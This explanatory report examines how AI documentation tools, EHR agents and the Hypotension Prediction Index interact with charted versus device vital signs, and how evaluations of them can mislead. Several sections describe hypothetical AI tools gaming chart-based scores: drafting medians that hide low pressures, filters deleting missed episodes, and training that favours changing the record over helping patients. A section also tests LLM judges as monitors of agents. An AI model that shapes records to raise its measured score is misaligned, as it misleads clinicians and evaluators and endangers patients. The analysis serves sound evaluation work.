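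The record of what the nurse said is harder to access. Only the nurse who made the recording can read the transcript, and only during her shift. Nobody at the hospital can play back the audio. Microsoft explains this in two ways, saying in one answer that it does not retain audio files after processing and in another that it keeps audio, transcripts and drafts for up to 90 days. A hospital that wants to compare drafts with filed values would need to arrange access before it starts using the tool.

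### How accurate are the drafts?

The most relevant test comes from Microsoft itself. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) used 149 transcripts of nurses' dictation from three hospitals, in which annotators had marked 1,788 observations. The best model, GPT-4.1 with worked examples in its instructions, reached an average F1 score of 92.4 per cent. F1 combines the share of observations the model found with the share of its entries that were right. If those two shares were equal, the model would miss or misfile about one observation per transcript, since transcripts averaged 12 observations.

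Vital signs are probably easier to record correctly than that average suggests. The errors Corbeil and colleagues describe arose when the model had to choose a value on a medical scale or work out an identifier the nurse had not stated, and a spoken heart rate requires neither. But they give no separate result for vital signs, and short dictations are easier to process than a conversation with a patient. The reference answers were also uncertain. Two expert annotators who labelled the same sample of synthetic dictations agreed 86.8 per cent of the time.

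Outside teams have since built their own systems for those synthetic dictations, including the ones in *Team MKC at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (2026) and *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026). Their results apply to the task in general, not to Dragon Copilot. No one appears to have published an independent study of the vital signs that either commercial product drafts.

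Independent evidence does exist on AI scribes that write up consultations. *One note in three* (2026) counts errors in three deployed products. One product replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. In another consultation, where the patient's name was inaudible, the same product called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. These scribes had no access to a patient record. A tool inside the EHR would have it, so it should not need to guess a name. The nifedipine error is more worrying for a flowsheet, because it is plausible enough to pass an automatic check.

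### Four ways to influence the record

A tool can affect the record by writing a value, choosing which device reading to offer, rejecting readings as artefacts, or prompting staff to take a measurement. All of these can happen without anyone intending to improve the tool's score.

**Writing a value.** Mercy, a group of 44 hospitals based in St. Louis, has been piloting Dragon Copilot. One of its nursing informatics staff told HealthLeaders that if a nurse says only "pulses are palpable", the AI fills in every pulse, because she has not said which ones she felt. If she checked only the feet, the chart also shows normal findings at sites she didn't check. Mercy teaches its nurses to speak more precisely, and Microsoft also tells nurses not to expect the product to infer missing details. That advice is in tension with Microsoft's promise, in a blog post, of accurate documentation "without changing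 nurse behavior".

**Choosing which reading to offer.** *Cerner bedside monitor documentation change*, a hospital training page, describes a nurse filling in the column for 12:30 to 12:44 at 13:42. The software offers the readings from the last minute of that range, so if the patient's blood pressure was low only from 12:32 to 12:41, the nurse sees a normal value. The software follows a fixed rule and doesn't use AI. An AI drafting tool that picked a "representative" reading could hide the same episode, as the hourly median did for the invented patient.

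Some systems show that a value came from a device. On Northern Light Health's vital signs form, a purple diamond marks each monitor reading, with the device's time underneath (*Vital Signs Component*, 2025). The nurse can see where the number came from, but not which other readings the system might have offered.

An AI tool may reject readings as artefacts, as people already did with the crying baby in Mississippi and the anaesthesia readings that clinicians invalidated by hand. The risk for an evaluation is greatest when the same model produces the forecasts and filters the readings. If the filter rejects any reading far from the model's prediction, it will reject a sudden fall to 58 that the model failed to forecast, and the evaluation will not count the miss. Suppose the tool forecasts 70 of 100 real episodes, and the filter deletes 15 of the 30 that it missed. Measured sensitivity then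 rises from 70 to 82 per cent. This example is hypothetical, but it could happen if someone reused the forecasting model as the filter to save work.

**Prompting staff to measure.** When a nurse pauses a Dragon Copilot recording, the screen shows her what she "still needs" to document. This reminder may add entries for patients whose nurses use the tool, making them harder to compare with patients whose nurses don't. Prompts that follow an alert can also inflate measured sensitivity, as in the earlier example of alert-driven charting.

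Prompts to re-measure have a more predictable effect if they appear only after bad readings. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure averages 142 mmHg, and each reading is equally likely to be 136 or 148. With one reading, she meets a target of below 140 half of the time. If staff repeat only high readings, once each, and count the last reading, she meets the target three quarters of the time, with no change in her health.

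Kottke, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program*, studied American clinics where staff were supposed to repeat, after a rest, any reading of 130/80 or above. After the clinics adopted automatic monitors, 69.9 per cent of all readings were below 140/90, compared with 81.5 per cent of the last readings at each visit. Among the last readings for patients with hypertension, a systolic pressure of exactly 138 was more common than expected.

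Repeating a high reading is good practice because a patient who has just walked in may need time to settle, and the second reading may well be more accurate. But it creates a problem for evaluators because nobody repeats the falsely low readings. If a new AI tool prompts more repeats than staff used to make, recorded control will improve even if the tool does nothing else.

### Blood pressures and payment targets

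In England, the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) pays general practices partly according to how many patients with high blood pressure meet a target, so practices record a measure that affects their own income.

In UK practice records, such targets were associated with an excess of readings ending in the even digit just below the target. The odds of that ending were 1.47 times as high for systolic pressure in patients with diabetes, and 1.65 times as high in those with chronic kidney disease. Over the same ten years, the share of systolic readings ending in zero fell from 70 to 27 per cent. Staff therefore recorded more exact numbers overall, but favoured those just below the target.

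The surplus doesn't prove dishonesty. A doctor might round 141 down to 138, repeat the measurement until a reading passes, or adjust treatment until the pressure is just low enough. Adjusting treatment helps the patient, but the chart looks the same in all three cases.

Rounding seems to have had little effect on the overall results. University of Nottingham's *Pay for performance targets do not improve patient health* describes a study of 470,725 patients with hypertension at 358 practices. Pulse reported that the share with controlled blood pressure did not change significantly after the payments began, and neither did the trend in adverse outcomes. Widespread rounding would have raised that share, so the distortion was probably confined to readings close to the target.

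The way the scheme treats missing readings can affect a practice's score more than rounding does. *COVID-19 pandemic impact on hypertension management in North East London* explains that QOF counts a patient with no blood pressure recorded in the past year as uncontrolled. Suppose a practice has 1,000 patients with hypertension, records a pressure for 900 and finds 700 on target. Its score is 70 per cent. If it records a pressure for only 600 the next year, and the same proportion of those patients are on target, its score falls to 47 per cent.

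Something similar happened across England, where the share of patients aged 79 or under with a record of meeting the target fell from 71 per cent in March 2020 to 47 per cent in February 2021, according to *Impact of COVID-19 on recorded blood pressure screening and hypertension management*. Queen Mary University of London's *Covid-19 had a significant impact on blood pressure recording* reports that, in an analysis of more than 224,000 patients in London, the pandemic had a major effect on whether practices recorded blood pressure but only a modest effect on whether it was controlled. An AI tool that reminded staff to record blood pressure would raise a QOF score for the same reason that the pandemic lowered it. More checking might also help patients, but we could not tell whether it had from the score alone.

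Comparisons with automatic measurement give some idea of how far hand-recorded values can differ from device readings. When the clinics studied by Kottke and colleagues replaced manual gauges with automatic monitors, average systolic pressure immediately rose by 5.1 mmHg. Patients' blood pressure does not rise that much from one month to the next, so most of the increase must have come from the change in method. In *Pilot Study of Intelligent Office Blood Pressure Measurement Model in Shanghai, China*, the recorded rate of blood pressure control was 90.2 per cent with conventional measurement and 42.0 per cent with an automated system.

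Recorded values can still be biased when a device displays the reading digitally but a person decides what to record. *Terminal Digit Preference and Threshold Avoidance in Digital Blood Pressure Measurements* covers 51,875 pregnant women in five low- and middle-income countries. Repeating and averaging the measurements reduced the preference for certain final digits but did not remove the tendency to avoid values at treatment thresholds.

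### How a tool could learn to improve the chart

Tuning can push an AI tool in the same direction, even though the tool has no income to protect. Suppose a hospital tries two versions of a drafting tool and keeps the one that charts fewer MAPs below 65. In 1,000 patient-hours, 100 hours contain a 12-minute dip below 65. The first version drafts the reading taken on the hour, which falls within such a dip about one time in five, so 20 low values reach the chart. The second drafts the hourly median, which a 12-minute dip is too short to pull below 65, so no low values reach the chart. The hospital keeps the second version and reports that low blood pressure has disappeared, although the patients' pressures were the same under both versions.

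Automatic training works in much the same way, except that it compares far more versions and nobody looks at most of them. If the score comes from the chart and the tool can affect the chart, training will favour any change that raises the score. Treating patients better can raise it, but selecting a different reading is usually easier. A developer could inspect the finished tool and find only a reasonable preference for stable values.

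This pressure may be weak for current drafting tools. Corbeil and colleagues scored their models against annotators' readings of what the nurse had said, and that scoring doesn't favor normal values. The risk would grow if a company trained one system both to draft the flowsheet and to reduce charted complications, or if a hospital chose between products by their effect on a charted quality measure.

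### What a nurse's approval shows

Microsoft and Epic both rely on nurses to catch errors in the drafts, but the sources here don't report how often nurses correct them. Microsoft's guide for managers lists dashboard figures such as clicks saved, recordings made and cells filled, but no correction rate. Mercy tracks overtime and the time nurses spend on documentation. These are sensible measures of whether a tool saves work, but they can't show whether the charted values are right.

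A correction rate would be hard to interpret by itself. Suppose nurses edit 25 of every 1,000 drafted values at each of two hospitals. In the first, those 1,000 values contain 25 errors and the nurses fix them all. In the second, they contain 76 errors and the nurses fix 25, which leaves 51 in the chart. To tell the two hospitals apart, someone has to check a sample of the values that nurses accepted unchanged.

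Nurses will probably miss some errors because they are busy, most drafts are right, and accepting a value takes less effort than changing it. Microsoft's *Model and coach review of AI-generated output* advises trainers to present review as "a quick step, not extra work". That may encourage nurses to review the drafts, but it is unlikely to get them to take the time to compare the drafts with the monitor.

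Default text makes a nurse's approval even less reliable. Epic's macros can fill in a standard description, such as a bandage that is "clean, dry, and intact". What the nurse says aloud overrides the default, but if she says nothing because she didn't look, the reassuring description stays in the chart.

### AI agents that write to health records

An AI agent can go beyond drafting and file entries in the record itself. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a simulated EHR with 100 patient profiles and 300 tasks, half of which involve changing the record. In one type of task, a clinician says she has just measured a blood pressure of 118/77 and asks the agent to file it. The best model in early 2025 completed 69.67 per cent of all tasks but only 54 per cent of those that changed the record. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026)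 reports that GPT-4.1 reached 91 per cent on a second version of the benchmark, which gave agents better tools, examples and a memory.

These scores are limited because the original benchmark never carries out the agent's entries. It checks that the request is readable, returns a success message, and later grades the text of the request. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to two addresses on the benchmark's own server. One address created the order and the other rejected it, but during the benchmark an agent would have received a success message for both.

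They also ran 50 tasks five times each with two small models, at two randomness settings. With the larger model at the higher setting, the agent tried to write an entry in at least one run for 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the entries differed between identical runs. In 26, the agent wrote an entry in some runs but not others, and in 18 it recorded different values. The smaller model's entries varied less, and they never varied when the task was to record an observation.

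These models are tiny by current standards, with eight billion parameters or fewer, and when an agent passed a task every time, what it actually ordered never changed. The experiment therefore shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, but it doesn't show whether strong ones do. More generally, it shows that a benchmark's score can hide variation, as it did in 22 of the 43 tasks, where the benchmark gave the same failing verdict each time.

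Developers increasingly use a second AI model to judge an agent's work. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six such judges by planting single errors in correct MedAgentBench runs, for example a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a misreported value. The table shows how much more often the judges flagged a faulty run than its correct original, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless:

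| What the judge could see | Errors that left the final answer unchanged | Errors that changed it | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The judges became useful only when they could compare the agent's actions with the data it had received. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help them overall, and it made misreported values harder to catch. This may be because a fluent explanation makes a wrong number look justified.

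The benchmark's original grader passed all 38 runs in which Ghafouri had planted an error by deleting a laboratory check that should have come before an order. AI judges combined with a rule-based checker that could read the full record caught 97 per cent of the planted errors. That figure is probably too high, because Ghafouri had also used a rule-based checker to select the correct runs, and real errors may not resemble planted ones.

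Later benchmarks have started to check the result of an agent's request as well as the request itself. *PhysicianBench* (2026) compares benchmarks partly by whether they inspect the record after the agent has acted. But if a clinician misreads the monitor and tells the agent that the blood pressure is 118/77, an agent that files 118/77 still passes this check, and nothing in the record would reveal the mistake.

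## When is the device wrong and the chart the better record?

The chart is often the better record when the device has misread the patient, or when the question is how ill the patient is rather than what the sensor measured. In one large study of intensive care monitors, experts found that nearly nine in ten of the heart rhythm alarms they checked were false. Device data also provide no independent check on an AI tool that reads the same sensor, as the history of the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) shows.

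### What a monitor does to the signal

A bedside monitor filters the signal to remove noise, searches what remains for heartbeats or breaths, and averages the result over several beats or seconds. Each step can hide a real change or create a false one. The monitor does all this before exporting any data, and researchers then apply their own artefact filters.

Suppose a patient's SpO2 drops from 98 to 86 per cent for ten seconds. A monitor that averages over eight seconds shows 86 at the lowest point, but one that averages over 16 seconds never shows less than 90.5, because its average always includes at least six normal seconds. If a software update lengthens the averaging time from eight seconds to 16, the monitor will immediately record fewer short drops below 90 even though the patients are the same, and nobody can undo the change from the exported numerics.

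Averaging can also affect whether an event is counted. Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, counted hypotension when three consecutive 20-second MAP averages were below 65 mmHg. Suppose a patient's MAP falls from 70 to 60 mmHg for exactly one minute. If the fall begins at the start of an interval, the averages are 60, 60 and 60, which counts as an event. If it begins halfway through an interval, they are 65, 60, 60 and 65, which doesn't count because only two are below 65.

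Detection also depends on the monitor's rules and settings. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) studied monitors at the University of California, San Francisco. These were set to flag ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, after six abnormal beats in a row at 100 a minute or more. An update that required ten beats would make the rhythm look less common. The monitors also had a mode for patients with pacemakers, without which the software could mistake paced beats for an abnormal rhythm. Staff had to switch this mode on, and had done so for only a third of those patients.

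Even correct readings can produce a misleading alarm log. One UCSF patient with an irregular heartbeat averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's alarm limit of 130, and set off 15,433 high-heart-rate alarms in six days. Most would presumably not have sounded at the manufacturer's limit of 150.

### False alarms in 77 intensive care beds

Drew and colleagues stored every waveform, alarm and alarm setting from UCSF's five adult intensive care units in March 2013. Over those 31 days, the monitors of 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day.

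Four nurse scientists then judged every alarm of six types that the hospital considered important:

| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and pumps no blood) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (no beat for three seconds) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
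| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow abnormal rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |
| **All six** | **12,671** | **88.8%** |

One patient produced 5,725 of these alarms, or 45 per cent. That patient's heartbeats were too faint for the software in most of the ECG leads (the different electrical views of the heart), although one lead showed them well. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the remaining alarms were also false, so the patient does not explain the overall result.

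The 88.8 per cent applies only to alarms, which sound when the software finds something extreme, so it is not the error rate for monitor readings in general. But if an evaluator took labels for dangerous rhythms from the alarm log, most of those labels would be false.

The ECG waveforms were far more reliable than the alarms the software generated from them. Reviewers could settle 94 per cent of cases by looking at all seven ECG leads. In one case, six leads seemed to show a life-threatening rhythm, probably because the patient was brushing their teeth. The seventh lead, which the bedside screen did not routinely display, showed a normal rhythm.

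The reviewers also used the chart to decide which alarms were true. They could count an asystole alarm as false if it had lasted more than a minute and the health record mentioned no collapse or cardiac arrest. That is reasonable, because intensive care staff would notice if a patient's heart stopped for a minute, but it means that a widely cited measure of device error relies partly on what staff wrote down.

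### Errors that last

A false alarm is usually brief, and the waveform often exposes it. Other device errors persist for hours and look like ordinary data.

Pulse oximeters can read too high in patients with darker skin. An oximeter estimates blood oxygen from how blood absorbs red and infrared light, and skin pigment also affects that light. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings from patients in Michigan with arterial blood tests taken at nearly the same time. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96 per cent, the blood test showed less than 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of measurements from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from White patients.

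A nurse who copies the monitor's SpO2 into the flowsheet also copies the pulse oximeter's error, so the charted value is no more accurate. The arterial blood gas result, also in the health record, is more accurate than either. If an evaluator uses SpO2 to label cases of low oxygen, an AI tool could appear equally accurate in Black patients and other patients while missing more cases in Black patients.

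In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance that recommends testing oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. Its 2013 guidance recommended testing on as few as ten people, at least two of them with dark skin. The newer recommendations are for manufacturers and do not correct readings that hospitals have already stored.

Arterial lines can also give false readings, because a bubble, clot or kink can damp the pressure wave, lowering its peaks and raising its troughs. A true pressure of 120/60 might then appear as 100/70. The mean is about 80 in both cases, so the error would hardly affect a study of MAP, but it would affect a tool that uses systolic pressure or the shape of the wave. Davies and colleagues relied on the monitor's beat detection software to remove flushed and badly damped signals, which made up 1.1 per cent of their arterial-line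 data.

Sensor height also matters, because each centimetre above the heart lowers the reading by about 0.7 mmHg. Suppose that at 02:10 staff lowered the invented patient's bed by 27 centimetres, left the sensor on its pole, and noticed twelve minutes later. Her MAP would appear to fall from 78 to 58 and then recover, while the waveform stayed clean throughout. The flowsheet, with 78 at 02:00 and 76 at 03:00, would be the more accurate record of her blood pressure.

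Some readings end up under the wrong patient's name. In a pilot phase, Drew and colleagues found that they could not depend on the record numbers staff had entered into the monitors. To assign the waveforms to the right patients, they had to use the bed-transfer history in the hospital's health record to work out who had been in each bed at each moment.

### What a nurse can add

A nurse can check a number against the patient. For example, a nurse at the University of Mississippi Medical Center might see that a baby is crying and leave the fast heart rate out of the chart. That judgement is useful for a tool meant to detect infection, because a heart rate alone doesn't show why the heart is beating fast.

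The case for trusting the nurse's charted value is stronger for respiratory rate, because monitors often measure it badly. Drew and colleagues show monitors displaying four breaths a minute for a patient who was breathing adequately on a ventilator, and 162 for the patient who was probably brushing their teeth. Anyone watching these patients' chests would have seen that both rates were wrong.

That argument assumes that the nurse counts. A nurse who writes 18 from habit has added nothing to the record.

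### Nurses against an automatic record in Boston

One way to compare two records without knowing the true values is to see which better predicts what happens next. Hug, Clifford and Reisner (2011) did this in *Clinician blood pressure documentation of stable intensive care patients*, using data from a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2005. The charting software filled in the current pressure from the arterial line, and the nurse accepted or edited it.

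The researchers built an alternative record from the same arterial lines. An algorithm scored the quality of each ten-second segment of waveform from 0 to 100, based on the shape of the pulses and their similarity to earlier ones. It discarded segments below a chosen score and took the median of what remained from the last six minutes.

Hug and colleagues compared the two records at 35,659 moments when a nurse had charted a pressure and the patient had been stable for at least four hours. They asked whether a MAP of 70 or below predicted low pressure within the next four hours. They counted pressure as low only when the nurse's value and the automatic one were both 70 or below at the same time, so that neither record alone defined the outcome.

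| Record | Low readings | Share followed by low pressure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 2,065 | 39% | 21% | 96% |
| Automatic, strict filter | 1,073 | 74% | 21% | 99% |
| Automatic, loose filter | 2,304 | 46% | 28% | 96% |
| Automatic, no filter | 10,404 | 11% | 29% | 71% |

(Specificity is the share of moments not followed by low pressure at which the record showed a normal value.)

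The automatic record did better than the nurses' charting with a suitable filter, but much worse without one. Nearly nine in ten of the unfiltered record's low readings were not followed by low pressure. The loose filter removed about 8,000 of these false warnings and lost only 47 correct ones. The comparison therefore supports using cleaned telemetry, but it also shows how much useful filtering the nurses were doing.

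The nurses' charted pressures may be better warnings than the table suggests. A nurse who charts a low pressure may also treat it, and if the treatment works, the reading counts as a false warning. Hug and colleagues checked this by adding large increases in blood-pressure drugs to the outcome. The automatic record still had higher sensitivity, but the gap narrowed from about seven percentage points to four.

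The strict filter may also have had an advantage. The number of moments stays at 35,659 however strict the filter is, which suggests that moments with no usable signal counted as normal pressure. In real use, the tool would have no reading at those moments.

This study used automatic values only from moments when a nurse charted, so its comparison leaves out episodes that the telemetry recorded between entries. It also did not include patients who were already unstable, whom nurses are likely to watch most closely.

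### Counting breaths in Chicago

In a smaller study, the respiratory rates that nurses charted predicted transfers to intensive care within 24 hours better than automatic readings did. *Accuracy Comparisons between Manual and Automated Respiratory Rate for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2018) describes the study, in which patients on a cancer ward at the University of Chicago wore a wireless device that recorded their respiratory rate every 15 minutes. The researchers paired each charted rate with the latest automatic one to compare them.

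The charted rates had an AUC of 0.67 and the automatic ones 0.60. At cut-offs with similar specificity, the charted rates identified 45 per cent of the cases and the automatic rates 22 per cent. The two methods recorded different things, since their correlation was only 0.38, compared with 0.86 for heart rate.

The researchers suggest that nurses chart a standard respiratory rate for patients who look well and count breaths properly when a patient worries them. A high charted rate would then reflect the nurse's concern as well as the patient's breathing. The automatic device's reading, by contrast, changes whenever the patient moves or feels anxious.

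This result is fragile. The 1,402 pairs came from 51 admissions, and only five patients went to intensive care, so one unusual patient could have produced the difference. The analysis also treated repeated readings from one patient as if they came from different people, which makes the difference (p = 0.011) look more certain than it is.

Differences in design help reconcile the two studies. Nurses in Boston mostly accepted or edited the monitor's own number, so their records were unlikely to contain anything the monitor lacked. Nurses in Chicago made a separate measurement, or at least a separate judgement. Boston's outcome, low blood pressure, is a physical event, while Chicago's, transfer to intensive care, is a decision by staff, who may have looked at the charted respiratory rate when they made it. The better-performing record in Boston had also passed a quality filter built on the full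 waveform, whereas the Chicago comparison used single readings from the device.

The Boston study is the stronger one because it is much larger. It is good evidence that filtered arterial pressures can replace charted ones as inputs to a tool that predicts low blood pressure. It offers little evidence about respiratory rate, for which the nurse's count may still be useful.

### How the Hypotension Prediction Index learned from selected data

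Using only device data isn't enough to avoid the chart's problems. The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), made by Edwards Lifesciences, is an example. Its input and its labels both come from the arterial waveform, so no nurse or flowsheet is involved.

The original study of the Hypotension Prediction Index reported an AUC of 0.95 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, noticed that the study's ROC curve looked too good. At one threshold, the index appeared to predict more than 60 per cent of hypotensive events with practically no false alarms.

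They traced this to the way the developers had chosen examples for training and testing:

- A positive example was a moment 5, 10 or 15 minutes before hypotension, whatever the MAP was at that moment.
- A negative example was the midpoint of a 30-minute stretch in which MAP never fell to 75 or below.

No negative example could therefore have a MAP below 75. In the data that Davies and colleagues later analysed, hypotension followed within 15 minutes in only 18 per cent of moments when a patient's MAP was 72. The selection rule could keep any of those moments but excluded the other 82 per cent, so in the selected data a MAP of 72 was always followed by hypotension. A model could score very well by learning that one fact and ignoring the rest of the waveform.

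The test data followed the same rule, so the same flaw made the test easy to pass. Enevoldsen and Vistisen found that three of eight later validation studies used this selection, and another three showed the same suspicious curve without explaining how they had chosen their examples. One study that avoided the problem reported an AUC of 0.768, but from only 77 events.

Even with a fairer rule, a test on chosen examples can't show how often an alarm at the bedside is correct, because most moments in an operation are neither shortly before hypotension nor in the middle of a long stable stretch. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, an editorial published with the critique, called for new validation studies free of selection bias.

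### The defence, and a simpler alarm

Davies and colleagues, several of whom worked for Edwards Lifesciences, replied with a new analysis of 2,022 patients from nine earlier studies. They took every usable 20-second reading outside a hypotensive episode and checked what followed. For arterial-line data, the AUC for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead was 0.923, compared with 0.957 under the original method. They concluded that the index predicts hypotension well regardless of the testing method.

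But the current MAP alone reached 0.932. The new analysis addressed the complaint about the inflated score and confirmed the more important one, that the index seemed to add little to the MAP already on the screen.

Davies and colleagues gave several reasons for still preferring the index. MAP is not one of its 23 features, and at a MAP of 75 the index can be anywhere from 7 to 98. They also argue that any vital sign predicts its own near future well, since a pressure has to pass through 70 on its way to 65, so MAP's high AUC comes mostly from this continuity. That is true, but it applies equally to the index if the index mostly follows MAP. A model can also reconstruct MAP from other features of the pressure wave, and the range of 7 to 98 gives only the extremes among millions of readings.

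Their most practical objection is that treating every patient at 72 would be unnecessary for 82 per cent of them. However, that figure applies to readings of exactly 72. An alarm set at 72 also sounds at 68 and 66, when hypotension is much closer.

Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, made the direct comparison in 100 surgical patients:

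| | HPI above 85 | MAP alarm at 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms followed by hypotension | 31.9% | 32.9% |

For predicting hypotension five minutes ahead, the AUC was 0.89 for the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) and 0.88 for mean arterial pressure (MAP). A MAP alarm set at 73 mmHg agreed with the HPI alarm 97 per cent of the time. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *CON*, argue that the HPI needs new validation or a complete rebuild to improve on a free MAP alarm, and note that the main conclusion of one published validation study has since been retracted.

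Newer data from intensive care look worse for the index. In *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* (2026), the MAP already averaged 63.4 mmHg when correct alarms came, and the average warning time was 103 seconds. The alert rule may take up some of that time, since the pop-up appears only after two consecutive 20-second updates unless the index reaches 100, according to Edwards Lifesciences' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software*.

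Shared data can also make a sensor fault count as a success for the tool. Suppose an arterial sensor sits ten centimetres too high and reads 7 mmHg low throughout an operation. The patient's true MAP drifts from 78 to 70, which is harmless, but the monitor shows 71 and then 63. The index gives a warning, the monitor then shows hypotension, and the evaluator records a correct prediction even though the patient was never hypotensive. More data from the same line would not reveal the error, but a cuff on the other arm would.

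### Trials scored by the monitor that runs the index

Randomised trials can show whether using the index changes anything for patients, but many take their main result from the same monitor that runs the index. *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery* describes the usual design, in which every patient is connected to the monitor and staff cover it completely in the control group. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* reports that the trial randomised 60 patients, and that their median time with hypotension was 8.0 minutes with the index and 32.7 minutes without. A 2025 pilot trial in face and throat surgery, *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, found 7 minutes with the index and 46 without.

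Using one type of monitor in both groups is fairer than using two, but staff in the index group guide treatment by the readings later used to determine the result, while staff in the control group may rely on something else.

In *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*, Abd Halim, Masdar and colleagues (2026) randomised 100 women having planned caesareans in Kuala Lumpur and analysed 96. All wore a finger cuff connected to the HPI monitor, which supplied the outcome data. Anaesthetists in the index group could see that monitor, while those in the control group relied on an arm cuff that inflated every one to three minutes. The time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.24 mmHg with the index and 1.67 mmHg without it.

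Suppose one woman in each group has a true MAP of 70, but the finger cuff reads 8 mmHg too low in both. In the control group, the anaesthetist sees 70 on the arm cuff and does nothing, while the hidden finger-cuff monitor records 62. In the index group, the anaesthetist sees 62 and gives a drug until the monitor shows 68. The trial records hypotension in the first woman and successful treatment in the second, although neither had low blood pressure. Evaluating an insulin system with readings from its own glucose sensor creates the same bias.

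An error like that is unlikely to explain the whole difference in Kuala Lumpur. Women in the index group also had less nausea and vomiting, which a finger cuff cannot influence, though that difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. A more likely explanation is that continuous pressure readings help, with or without a prediction. The trial can't separate the effect of the readings from that of the prediction, because the control group had neither.

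### Results that do not come from the monitor

Kidney injury, complications and death are better tests of benefit because the pressure monitor does not measure them. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), the largest HPI trial in the evidence here, analysed 917 patients randomised at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1 per cent of patients with the index and 7.0 per cent without it, and complications occurred in 31.9 and 29.7 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the kidney injury result is compatible with anything from roughly half the risk to one and a half times the risk.

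This trial had the opposite weakness to the smaller ones, because it did not collect blood pressures during surgery. Nobody can tell whether the index failed to prevent hypotension or prevented it without helping the kidneys. In *Beyond the numbers*, da Hora Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026) raise this problem and point out that patients in the index group received more blood-pressure drugs, which can themselves affect blood flow in the kidneys. Telemetry would have been valuable here as evidence of what the treatment did to blood pressure.

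Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2025) pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients in their meta-analysis, *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*. They found the same split between the two kinds of outcome. Hypotension lasted about 20 minutes less with the index, but kidney injury, complications, deaths and length of stay did not change significantly. They rated the hypotension results at high risk of bias, largely because staff knew which patients had the index. Most of the data on patient outcomes came from the 917-patient trial, so the meta-analysis adds little independent confirmation.

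Another trial, Edwards Lifesciences' *HPI (Hypotension Prediction Index) Care Trial*, is under way but no longer recruiting. It planned to enrol 350 heart surgery patients. Its aim is to reduce the average duration of hypotension, so even a clearly positive result would not show whether patients recover better.

### Which record suits which question

The better record depends on what an evaluator wants to know:

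| Question | Better evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When did the pressure fall, and for how long? | Arterial waveform, or frequent numerics after a check for artefacts | The chart usually misses the start and end |
| Did the patient have a dangerous heart rhythm? | ECG waveform from every lead | Most alarms are false, and one clean lead can settle the matter |
| Was oxygen low in a patient with darker skin? | Arterial blood test in the health record | Monitor and flowsheet share the oximeter's error |
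| How fast was the patient breathing? | A full one-minute count, if someone made one | Movement misleads the monitor, and a charted 18 may be a habit |
| Whose readings are these? | Bed-transfer history | Staff may have entered the wrong number in the monitor |
| Were staff worried about the patient? | Chart, including the times of entries | A monitor records at the same pace whether or not anyone is concerned |
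| Did a blood pressure tool change blood pressure? | Telemetry from a separate sensor | The tool's own sensor can make its errors look like successes |
| Did the tool help patients recover? | Laboratory results, complications and survival | Less time below 65 mmHg has not so far meant fewer injured kidneys |

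## How can a hospital keep a raw archive that the AI tool cannot change?

A hospital can copy readings as they leave the bedside devices, before the EHR or any AI tool receives them, and send the copy to a store that accepts new data but rejects changes. The tool and its supplier have no access to that store. Several hospitals keep large archives of raw telemetry, mainly for research, but many are missing data for a substantial share of patients or hours. As of late 2026, neither EU nor US law specifically requires hospitals to keep telemetry for testing AI.

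### Where to take the copy

The central station or gateway is usually the best place to copy the data, because data from many monitors come together there. One stream then goes to the EHR and another to the archive. Later steps on the way to the EHR cannot affect the archive, whether a sampling rule picks one value an hour, the holding area deletes unvalidated readings after 72 hours, or an AI tool drafts a "representative" pressure. The invented patient's low pressures from 02:10 to 02:22 would remain in the archive in each case.

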